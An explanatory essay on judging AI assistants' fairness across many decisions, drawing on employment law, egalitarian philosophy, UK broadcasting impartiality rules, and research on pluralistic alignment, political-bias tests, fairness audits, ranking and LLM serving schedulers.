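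The majority based its decision on the wording of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to classify staff in ways that deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of race. The law therefore protects each employee, and promoting 11 other black candidates did not help the four whom the exam had excluded. The majority cited an earlier case about an employer that refused to hire married women with preschool children. Even though 75% to 80% of the people in the job were women, that policy was illegal unless the job required it. The Court left open whether Connecticut's exam was illegal, and the state could still defend it by showing that it measured skills a supervisor needs.

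Justice Powell, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had confused two kinds of claim. An individual employee can show that an employer treated them differently because of their race. The four employees had shown something about a group, that a neutral-looking exam excluded black candidates at a higher rate. If only one black candidate had taken the exam, there would have been no meaningful rate to compare. Powell argued that when employees prove their case with group figures for one stage, the employer can answer with group figures for the whole process.

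He also warned that employers might respond by adopting quotas, or by merging the exam into a single overall assessment so that there was no separate stage to challenge. Connecticut could then have promoted both groups at about the same rate, which on these figures would have meant about seven black supervisors instead of 11.

Powell's warning applies to any standard that judges decisions one at a time, because whoever runs the process can often choose what counts as one decision. His argument about evidence is weaker as a defence of group totals. It is a reason to look at the whole process to see whether a group is at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show that the four employees got anything in return for their exclusion. Federal agencies at the time distinguished between these two uses of a total. They usually took no enforcement action if the process as a whole had no adverse effect on a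 group, but a person rejected because of one part of it could still go to court.

The best defense of group totals is that some benefits reach every member at once. If two users in a group chat both prefer cautious answers, one cautious answer makes it up to both of them. The objection applies when members of a group receive different things, such as when they have separate conversations or compete for jobs, or when their tastes only partly overlap. Proportional justified representation is open to this objection because it counts a win for any member as a win for the group.

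An operator can avoid the problem by keeping a record for each person, as long as the person comes back. Someone who applies for a job only once has no later decisions that could make up for an unfair one.

### Unequal stakes

Counting wins treats every decision as equally important. Suppose A and B share an assistant and disagree about how it should answer a medical question and which restaurant it should book. Each divides 10 points between the two decisions according to how much each decision matters to them. A gives 9 to the medical question and 1 to the restaurant, and B gives 6 and 4.

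| Who gets their way | Wins for A / B | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on the medical question, B on the restaurant | 1 / 1 | 9 | 4 |
| B on the medical question, A on the restaurant | 1 / 1 | 1 | 6 |

The win counts are the same in both outcomes, but A is far worse off in the second. If each decision went to whoever put more points on it, the result would be the first outcome, which has a total value of 13, compared with 7 for the second.

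However, B can do better by exaggerating. If B puts all 10 points on the medical question, B wins that decision and A wins the restaurant by 1 point to 0. B's true value rises from 4 to 6, and A's falls from 9 to 1. The 10-point limit still forces B to give up the restaurant. Without it, B could claim 100 points for each decision and win both. But if A expects this and also puts all 10 points on the medical question, their reports are identical and the operator can't tell who cares more. Averaging models also encourages exaggeration, as Feffer and colleagues showed.

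The operator could instead set the weights by type of decision, so that one medical question counts as much as 20 restaurant bookings for everybody. Nobody could then gain by overstating how much they care. But the weights would be wrong for some people, such as A if A has a severe nut allergy, since the choice of restaurant may then be more dangerous than the medical question. Fixed weights with exceptions for needs that a user can document would probably work better than either fixed weights or self-reported points alone, though the operator would have to ask some users for sensitive information.

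### Harm that later answers can't undo

Later good service can't make up for some mistakes, however heavily the operator weights them. Suppose an assistant wrongly says that two medicines are safe to take together, and the user ends up in hospital. If the operator counts this as 1,000 times as bad as a poor restaurant tip, then 1,001 good tips would put the user ahead in the total. A higher weight only raises the number of tips needed. The tips don't undo the harm, just as vaccine doses that arrive after people have fallen ill don't undo the illness.

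A minimum standard for every answer deals with this better than a weight does. Each answer must get the facts right and include any necessary warnings, whoever is asking and however well the assistant has served them before. The operator then uses totals only to choose among answers that meet the standard.

Someone who favours totals can accept such a minimum without giving up much. Most disagreements about length, tone or where to eat are small and recur often, so there are many chances to make up for a loss. It is harder when people disagree about the minimum itself, as respondents to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's survey did over guardrails. If one user sees a refusal to discuss a subject as basic safety and another sees it as a serious failure, a minimum standard settles the dispute in favour of the same user every time.

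### Complete lives or particular times?

Some philosophers think inequality can be wrong even if the person who was worse off later gets back everything they missed. Suppose Anna and Ben both live for 80 years. For the first 40, Anna is rich and Ben is her servant, and then they change places. If a year of privilege is worth 9 and a year of service is worth 3, each has a lifetime total of 480.

McKerlie's *Equality and Time* describes the complete lives view, which holds that people should be equal over their whole lives. On this view, this arrangement is not necessarily unjust, even though at every moment one of them is much better off than the other. The paper also describes an alternative, the simultaneous segments view, which compares people at each time and tries to minimise the sum of the inequalities. Larry Temkin has also argued that inequality between people at the same time can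 matter in itself.

The two views give different advice after the first 40 years:

| Second 40 years, value per year (Anna / Ben) | Lifetime totals (Anna / Ben) | Yearly gaps, summed |
|---|---|---|
| No change (9 / 3) | 720 / 240 | 480 |
| They change places (3 / 9) | 480 / 480 | 480 |
| Equality from now on (6 / 6) | 600 / 360 | 240 |

The complete lives view favours the exchange, and the simultaneous segments view favours equality from now on. Equality from now on would leave Ben 240 behind for good because, as McKerlie points out, the simultaneous segments view doesn't compensate for past inequality. On that view, the exchange is also no better than leaving Ben a servant for life, since the gap is 6 every year in both cases. That is hard to believe, and is a strong reason not to rely on this view alone.

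The main argument for judging equality over complete lives is that the person who bears the burden is the one who later gets the benefit. People often make such trades for themselves, for example when they study or save. Thomas Nagel accordingly held that equality concerns people's lives as a whole, not particular rewards at particular times. The view also explains why Ben has a claim at 40 that Anna doesn't have, and why it can be fair to give pensioners cheap bus tickets that young people can't get, provided the young will get them when they are pensioners.

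On the other hand, having to obey somebody is a relationship that exists at a particular time. Giving Ben a servant of his own when he is 40 arguably creates a second bad relationship without cancelling the first. Ben may also die before he turns 40. It also seems odd to tell a man who is suffering now that he has no complaint because he will be better off later.

A defender of the lifetime view can reply that the example is persuasive largely because it involves servitude, which would be wrong even if it caused no inequality. If Anna and Ben merely took turns having the better office, few people would object. In *Equality, Priority, and Time*, Kappel (1997) argues that such objections shouldn't lead egalitarians to revise the lifetime view. If egalitarians take the objections seriously, they should find a different account of their concern. One alternative is to give priority to people who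 are badly off because of how badly off they are, not because others have more. On that view, Ben would have a claim to help at 20 even if Anna didn't exist.

The objection to taking turns is weak if only the style of an assistant's answers is at stake. A user who gets concise answers in spring and detailed ones in autumn has not been subordinate to anyone. The objection is stronger if the assistant affects how much power people have over one another. An office assistant might settle every conflict over working hours in favour of the managers for a year, then in favour of the staff for a year. The two-year totals would be equal, but the staff would have had no say over their own hours for the first year.

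Users of an assistant are also much more likely to be gone before their turn comes than people are over a lifetime. Suppose an assistant ignored cautious users for six months and planned to favour them for the next six. If half of those remaining left each month, as in the earlier retention example, fewer than 2% of the original group would still be there to benefit.

### Why totals are sometimes the only fair standard

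Rejecting totals entirely leaves open what a fair decision would be when only one side can win. If A and B want different restaurants, booking one that neither likes would treat them equally but leave both worse off, and even a fair lottery would have a loser. If they eat out again next week, the assistant can book each person's choice once.

British broadcasting rules apply the same reasoning to political debate. The Broadcasting Code of Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, requires broadcasters to treat matters of political controversy with "due impartiality". How strictly they must avoid favouring one side depends on the subject and the programme, and they don't have to give every view equal time. They can achieve due impartiality within one programme or over a series taken as a whole, so a channel can devote an hour to one side of an argument if it gives the other side due weight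 elsewhere.

The conditions for balancing one programme with another are strict. The programmes must be on the same service, have an editorial link, deal with the same or related issues, go out within an appropriate period and aim at a similar audience. The broadcaster should normally tell the audience about the link on air. Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025) explain that a similar audience means that people who saw the first programme can choose to see the second. A single programme at 3 a.m. is therefore very unlikely to balance one at 8 p.m. If one side turns down a slot, the broadcaster must still present its views in some other way, such as through the interviewer's questions or a fair summary.

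The period over which a broadcaster can balance its coverage also depends on the stakes. On matters of major controversy, each programme must include a suitably wide range of significant views, unless "clearly linked and timely" programmes provide them. Local radio stations have more freedom and need only avoid giving undue prominence to particular views across all their programmes on an issue. Ofcom thus judges the stakes by category rather than by asking the parties how strongly they feel, and an assistant's operator could do the same.

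### A balancing programme that never came

A recent court case concerned a broadcaster that relied on a later programme it hadn't secured. On 12 February 2024, in the run-up to a general election, GB News aired an hour-long programme in which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, answered questions from a studio audience. The channel had invited the Labour leader, Keir Starmer, to do a similar programme, but he had not agreed, and the presenter told viewers only that the channel was "hoping" he would.

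In its decision on *People's Forum*, Ofcom found that GB News had broken the rules for major matters, because a programme that nobody had agreed to make could not balance one that had already gone out. GB News argued that the investigation had put Labour off. Ofcom replied that Labour was still considering the request a week after the broadcast, before Ofcom had announced any investigation.

Ofcom fined GB News £100,000, and the High Court rejected the channel's challenge on 4 December 2026. The judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, said "There was no plan B", according to RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026). GB News said it was considering an appeal.

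When a system promises to make up for today's decision later, the ruling suggests asking what will happen if the expected opportunity never arises. An assistant that books A's restaurant tonight can't guarantee that B will join the next dinner, but it can at least record what it owes B, and offer a compromise tonight if another dinner is unlikely.

People disagree about how strictly Ofcom applies its rules. Barnett (2026) reports in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality* that when an MP asked whether Ofcom was too lenient with GB News, Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, encouraged two critics to set up a left-wing version of the channel. That would provide balance across broadcasters, but the Code's definition of a series covers only programmes on the same service.

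### Separate users don't see each other's answers

The comparison with broadcasting works fairly well for a group chat, where everyone sees every answer, but it fails when users have separate conversations. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a proposed tax before an election, and it gives 500 the case for the tax and the other 500 the case against. The total is balanced, but nobody has heard both sides. A distributionally pluralistic model could produce this result if opinion were evenly divided.

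Viewers who see one programme in a series can watch the others. In 2020, in a case brought by the company behind the Russian channel RT, a UK court held that viewers must know that the programmes are linked, because otherwise it would be "a matter of chance" whether they knew about the others. A chatbot can't direct a user to the answer it gave to a stranger. Even if it could, the user would have little reason to read that answer when the chatbot could give both arguments itself.

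A chatbot could meet conditions like Ofcom's within one person's conversations by setting out one side, saying that the other will follow, and then providing it. The user might stop reading after the first part, but broadcasters face the same problem, as GB News pointed out in its defence. A chatbot has less need to spread the two sides out, because it can usually fit both into one answer, whereas a broadcaster may have only one party leader in the studio.

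Totals across separate users make more sense for the people and organisations that the answers are about. A university, for example, can reasonably judge the chatbot by how often it names the university to suitable students across all conversations. Political parties also care about their total exposure, but a balanced total is not enough for them. The same court said that the impartiality rules exist so that competing views are "expressed, heard, answered and debated". If 500 people hear an argument and a different 500 hear the reply, both sides have had equal exposure, but none of them has heard the argument answered.

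## What do current AI systems measure and enforce?

A chatbot that gives half its users the case for a tax and the other half the case against it has a balanced total, although every answer is one-sided. Whether a fairness score reveals this depends on when the evaluator takes the average. Suppose two groups score two answers from 0 to 1:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
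| Second answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |

Measuring the gap between the groups on each answer and then averaging the two gaps gives 1, the highest possible value. Averaging each group's scores first and then comparing the averages gives a gap of 0. The first method tests per-response fairness and the second tests cumulative fairness, but a paper could report either result as "the average gap between groups".

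With two groups, the gap between the averages is never larger than the average gap, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in the averages. The two measures are equal if the same group is ahead every time. A small average gap therefore guarantees a small gap between the averages, but the reverse is not true.

### One name for two fairness indices

Two papers from the same research team make this choice differently. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) trains a small model to predict how different groups answer survey questions. It uses federated learning, in which each group trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Each group gets an alignment score, which is its average over all the questions. The fairness index is then

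1 / (1 + (standard deviation of the groups' scores / mean of the groups' scores)²).

The index is 1 if all groups score the same. It stayed close to 1 for both PluralLLM and a centrally trained version. The centrally trained version took 1,180 rounds to converge, compared with 634 for PluralLLM, and its alignment scores were about 4% lower.

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) applies the same formula to each question and then averages the results. In the example above, PluralLLM's method gives an index of 1, because both groups average 0.5. APPA's method gives 0.5, because the standard deviation equals the mean on each answer. Comparing the two papers' indices directly would therefore mean comparing a cumulative standard with a per-response one.

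### How APPA uses each group's past rewards

APPA (Adaptive Preference Pluralistic Alignment) trains one language model to fit many groups. In one dataset the groups are countries, and in the other they are US demographic groups. In its main task, the model reads a survey question and states how likely people are to choose each option. Each training step has four parts:

1. The model answers a batch of questions.
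2. Each group uses a PluralLLM predictor to estimate its own members' answers, then sends the server a reward between 0 and 1 for how closely the model matched them.
3. The server combines the groups' rewards for each answer into a single reward.
4. The server adjusts the model to earn higher combined rewards, and updates a record of how well each group has done.

The method of combining rewards depends on the fairness index for the batch. If it is at least 0.99, the server takes a plain average. This still allows some inequality: two groups with rewards of 0.72 and 0.88 have an index of 0.99. Below that threshold, the server gives more weight to groups with low past rewards. It keeps their records with the formula

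new record = 0.8 × old record + 0.2 × the group's average reward in this batch,

so old results fade, as in Kumar and Yeoh's method. A group's weight is

e^((1 − its record)/0.1) / the sum of the same expression over all groups.

If group A's record is 0.8 and group B's is 0.7, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73. The combined reward is the logarithm of the average of e^(weight × reward) across the groups. The table applies this formula to three possible answers.

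| Answer | A's reward | B's reward | Plain average | APPA's combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Compromise | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Suits B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

A plain average scores the three answers equally, while APPA gives the highest score to the answer that suits B, the group that has done worse. The formula itself does not reward compromise. If both groups had equal records, either one-sided answer would score 0.355 and the compromise 0.350, although this difference shrinks as the number of groups grows. The pressure towards equality comes from the record, which shifts weight to whichever group has fallen behind. APPA therefore uses past results when it trains a model, but its fairness index measures each question separately.

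Srewa and colleagues compared APPA with two simpler methods, one that always averages the rewards and one that uses only the lowest group's reward. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, on the global survey:

| Training method | Fairness index | Average score across groups | Worst-served group's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.939 | 0.682 | 0.672 |
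| Plain average | 0.970 | 0.839 | 0.812 |
| Lowest reward only | 0.9995 | 0.834 | 0.808 |
| APPA | 0.9994 | 0.861 | 0.843 |

APPA served both the average group and the worst-served group best, but whether it made the model more equal depends on the measure. On individual questions, the index rose from 0.939 before training to 0.9994 afterwards, which means the spread between groups fell from about 25% of the mean to about 2.5%. Across the whole survey, however, the worst-served group went from 0.010 below the average to 0.018 below it. This is because much of the original model's inequality on individual questions evened out across the survey, while the small differences that remained after training evened out less. The worst-served group was still much better off after training, with a score 0.171 higher.

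The largest gain for a worst-served group over plain averaging was 28%, on a task where Gemma ranked the survey options. APPA did not always score highest. On the US data, for example, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had a higher average score when it trained on the lowest reward alone (0.823) than with APPA (0.780). All these scores measure agreement with PluralLLM's predictions of what groups think, so errors in those predictions would affect both the training and the test.

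An earlier version shows how much the threshold matters. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), the adaptive rule switched to the plain average at an index of 0.9, which two groups reach even if one gets a reward of 0.8 and the other 0.4. The model already had an index of 0.97 or 0.98 on two of the measures before this training began, so the rule probably had little effect when training used them. With one of them, it matched plain averaging on most of the reported scores.

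APPA's record of how each group has fared stops when training ends. The finished model has no information about which group has done worse since its release, so it can't make up for an imbalance that develops in use.

### How developers test political even-handedness

Developers' published tests of political bias judge single responses or pairs of responses. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts. They cover 100 topics, each in five versions that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model gives each response a bias score from 0 to 1. It looks for five faults:

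- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying it
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Because each response gets its own score, a response that slants left and one that slants right can't cancel each other out. OpenAI also compared results by type of prompt and found that charged liberal prompts made its models less objective than charged conservative ones did. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models.

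OpenAI estimated from a sample of real use that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. The rate is low partly because few prompts are politically slanted. At that rate, a billion responses could still include up to 100,000 biased ones, and OpenAI doesn't report whether those responses favoured one side.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with paired prompts. For example, a model might write one persuasive essay for a Democratic healthcare policy and another for a Republican one. Each essay can be one-sided, as long as the two are equally helpful and well argued. A grader model would mark the pair down if one essay had three detailed paragraphs and the other only bullet points. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, compared with 97% for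 Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

These scores don't show which side did worse. A model that fails 68 of the 1,350 pairs scores 95% whether each side gets the weaker answer 34 times or one side gets it all 68 times. In the first case the model has no overall tilt, while in the second it consistently favours one party. Publishing the direction of each failure would distinguish the two cases without new prompts.

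The averages also give every pair the same weight, as Anthropic acknowledges. If a model were even-handed on nine topics and biased on a tenth, it would score 90%. But if half of people's political questions were about the tenth topic, half of the answers they got would be on the topic where the model is biased. Weighting topics by how often people ask about them would bring the score closer to what a group experiences over time.

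Graders disagree about some pairs too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed 85% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

None of these documents describes a running total for any group. Anthropic has reported on political bias with each model since February 2025. For example, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Claude Opus 5. These reports can show improvement from one model to the next, but not whether the same side kept getting the weaker answers. The paired test also covers only one response to one short prompt, so it would miss a bias that develops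 during a conversation.

### The same audit over thirteen months

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) repeated one fairness test three times between September 2025 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls to models from five providers. Each model read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's name, pronouns and university. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and half had attended less prestigious universities in the same countries.

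Founders from the elite universities got more money in all 16 runs of the main test. Facchini doesn't claim that this premium is unfair, since a degree might be a legitimate reason to invest. The study used the premium because it was large enough to track.

The models were much less stable than the bias. Of the four models Facchini tested in 2025, two had been retired a year later and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth, GPT-4.1, kept its name, but its elite premium fell from €16,950 to €12,966. A joint test of nine effects, including those of gender and origin, showed that GPT-4.1's pattern of bias had changed, although no single effect passed the strictest test. Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from about €37,000 to about €71,000 within five weeks.

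A replacement model can also show the same bias in a different part of the decision. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its 2026 successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only investment size would have concluded that the bias had shrunk by two-thirds, but the overall premium per application had more than doubled, from about €31,000 to €75,000.

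Each decision in the audit was independent of the others, so the study measured a per-decision difference three times, not a cumulative total. Because the premium always favoured the same group, it would add up over many decisions. If a fund used GPT-4.1 to assess 500 founders from each kind of university, a premium of €12,966 per founder would total about €6.5 million. Those investments might then make the founders from elite universities look stronger in later rounds, which would create a feedback loop.

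New York City requires employers to have AI hiring tools audited and accepts an audit result for up to a year. Facchini's results suggest that this is too long for a model the provider can change at any time. Facchini recommends repeating the audit whenever the model changes and recording which version produced each response. An operator who kept a running total of each group's losses would also need this record to tell whether the losses came from one faulty model or several in a row.

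### Running totals of attention

Researchers on search and recommendation have developed rules that enforce fairness over a sequence of results. A single ranking can't treat equally relevant items equally, because one of them has to come first and people look mostly at the top. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, therefore proposed amortised fairness, in which the attention an item receives over many rankings should be proportional to its relevance over the same rankings. They measure unfairness as

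the sum over all items of |total attention − total relevance|,

after scaling both so that they add up to 1 in each ranking.

Suppose two flats, A and B, appear in 20 searches. Their relevance is 0.52 and 0.48 each time, and the one listed first gets 70% of the attention. The fair totals of attention are 10.4 for A and 9.6 for B.

| Ranking | A's attention | B's attention | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
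| A first every time | 14 | 6 | 7.2 |
| A first 11 times, B first 9 times | 10.4 | 9.6 | 0 |

A system that keeps no record gives A more than twice as much attention as B when their relevance differs by 0.04. Keeping a record lets the system rank B first often enough for B to get its share.

Biega and colleagues' method chooses each new ranking to keep accumulated unfairness as low as possible while keeping ranking quality above a set minimum. This lets the system make up an item's shortfall in attention when doing so lowers ranking quality only slightly. If B is far behind but a poor match for the next search, the system can wait for a search that suits B better. They tested the method on simulated rankings of synthetic data and Airbnb listings, not on a live service.

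*Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (Morik, Singh and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler correction than earlier work. It adds a bonus to the relevance score of any item whose group has had too little exposure for its merit, in proportion to the group's accumulated shortfall. If two articles have relevance scores of 0.80 and 0.75, and the second article's group is 6 units behind, a bonus of 0.01 per unit raises the second article's score to 0.81 and puts it first. Because the shortfall accumulates, even a small imbalance eventually produces a bonus large enough to correct it.

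Their method keeps a record for each group, while Biega and colleagues' method keeps one for each item. As in the Connecticut promotion case, a group's total can balance even though one of its members never appears. Both methods also depend on accurate estimates of relevance. If a biased model overrates the relevance of graduates of elite universities, proportional exposure will preserve that bias.

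A chatbot that recommends flats or universities could use either rule, but it would need to estimate attention differently. Position is a reasonable guide to attention in a list of search results, but a chatbot might give one university a full paragraph and another a passing mention, and the user might ask a follow-up question about only one of them.

### Running totals of computing capacity

Language-model services also have to share processing time, which is a divisible benefit. If a server takes requests in the order they arrive, one client who sends thousands can make everyone else wait. A limit on each client's requests per minute prevents this but can leave the server idle when the other clients have nothing to send.

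*Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) presents a scheduler called the Virtual Token Counter. It counts the tokens (pieces of text) that the server processes for each client, and next serves the waiting client with the lowest count. In the paper's experiments, an output token counted twice as much as an input token because producing output takes more work than processing input.

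For example, suppose client A sends short requests, with 100 tokens of input and 100 of output, and client B sends long ones, with 1,000 of each. Each of A's requests counts as 300 and each of B's as 3,000. If both clients always have requests waiting, the server handles about ten of A's requests for each of B's. If the server counted requests instead, B would get ten times as much capacity as A. The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so the server adds output tokens to the count as it produces them.

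The scheduler is designed to disregard some past usage. Suppose A and B have counts of 50,000 and 52,000 when C returns from a long break with a count of 1,000. If C kept that count, it could take all the capacity until it had used another 49,000. The scheduler instead raises C's count to 50,000, the lowest among the active clients. C then competes on equal terms, and A and B lose nothing for having used capacity that C didn't want. The same rule would have Alice and Bob take turns from the moment Bob arrives.

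Sheng and colleagues prove a strong form of anytime fairness. While two clients both have requests waiting, the difference between the service they receive stays below a fixed limit. The limit depends on the server's memory size and the longest permitted input, but not on how long the clients have been competing. If the memory holds 10,000 tokens and inputs are no longer than that, the limit is 40,000 weighted tokens. In online fair division, by contrast, total envy can keep growing with the number of items. Server capacity is easier to share because a token uses the same server resources whoever receives it, and the scheduler doesn't need information about anyone's preferences.

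A token counter can't make an assistant's answers fair, because it measures only how much capacity each user has used. A user who wants cautious answers but gets 1,000 tokens of concise ones has used as much capacity as a user who wanted the concise ones.

### Judging an AI system by a sequence of answers

Bachmann and colleagues propose a more general way to test how an AI system treats the people it affects. They represent it as a social choice function, the name that voting theorists give to a rule that turns people's preferences into a decision:

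f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y.

Here *X* is the user's prompt, P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of *n* stakeholders, and *Y* is the response. The developer is not one of the stakeholders, because it decides what *f* does.

Voting theorists judge such rules by axioms, which a rule either satisfies or fails. Language models are too complex and variable for that, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting how often a model violates an axiom. One axiom, participation, requires that people never do worse by stating their preferences. To test this on the chatbot that recommends universities, an evaluator could run it with and without one stakeholder's preferences, then check which response that stakeholder would prefer. Ten stakeholders and 1,000 prompts would give 10,000 comparisons. The evaluator could also run the chatbot without anyone's preferences. If all the stakeholders preferred that response,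 consulting them would have made the result worse for everyone consulted.

Equal treatment is not a sufficient test, because a system that ignores everyone treats everyone equally. Bachmann and colleagues therefore look for evidence that each stakeholder influences the responses.

To judge fairness over time, they let *X*, the preferences and *Y* all be sequences. An evaluator could then check whether the chatbot in their earlier example keeps leaving out a suitable university. Leaving it out of one answer doesn't show unfairness, because the answer may have room for only three universities or the course may be unsuitable. The evaluator has to look at all the prompts for which the university was a reasonable answer.

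Suppose 40 of 200 students ask a chatbot about subjects that a particular university teaches. For each student, that university and five others are equally suitable, and the chatbot names three of the six. A fair system would name the university about 20 times. If the chatbot named it only twice, chance would be an implausible explanation, because random selection would rarely name it fewer than ten times. But if only four students had asked, random selection would leave it out of all four answers one time in 16. Small universities are the hardest to protect with such a test because collecting enough relevant prompts takes longest for them.

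Bachmann and colleagues have not run these tests, and they point out that the results would depend heavily on the choice of prompts. An evaluator would also need an independent judgement of which universities suit each student. If that judgement came from the chatbot, a university that the chatbot always overlooked would never count as suitable, and the test would not detect the omission.
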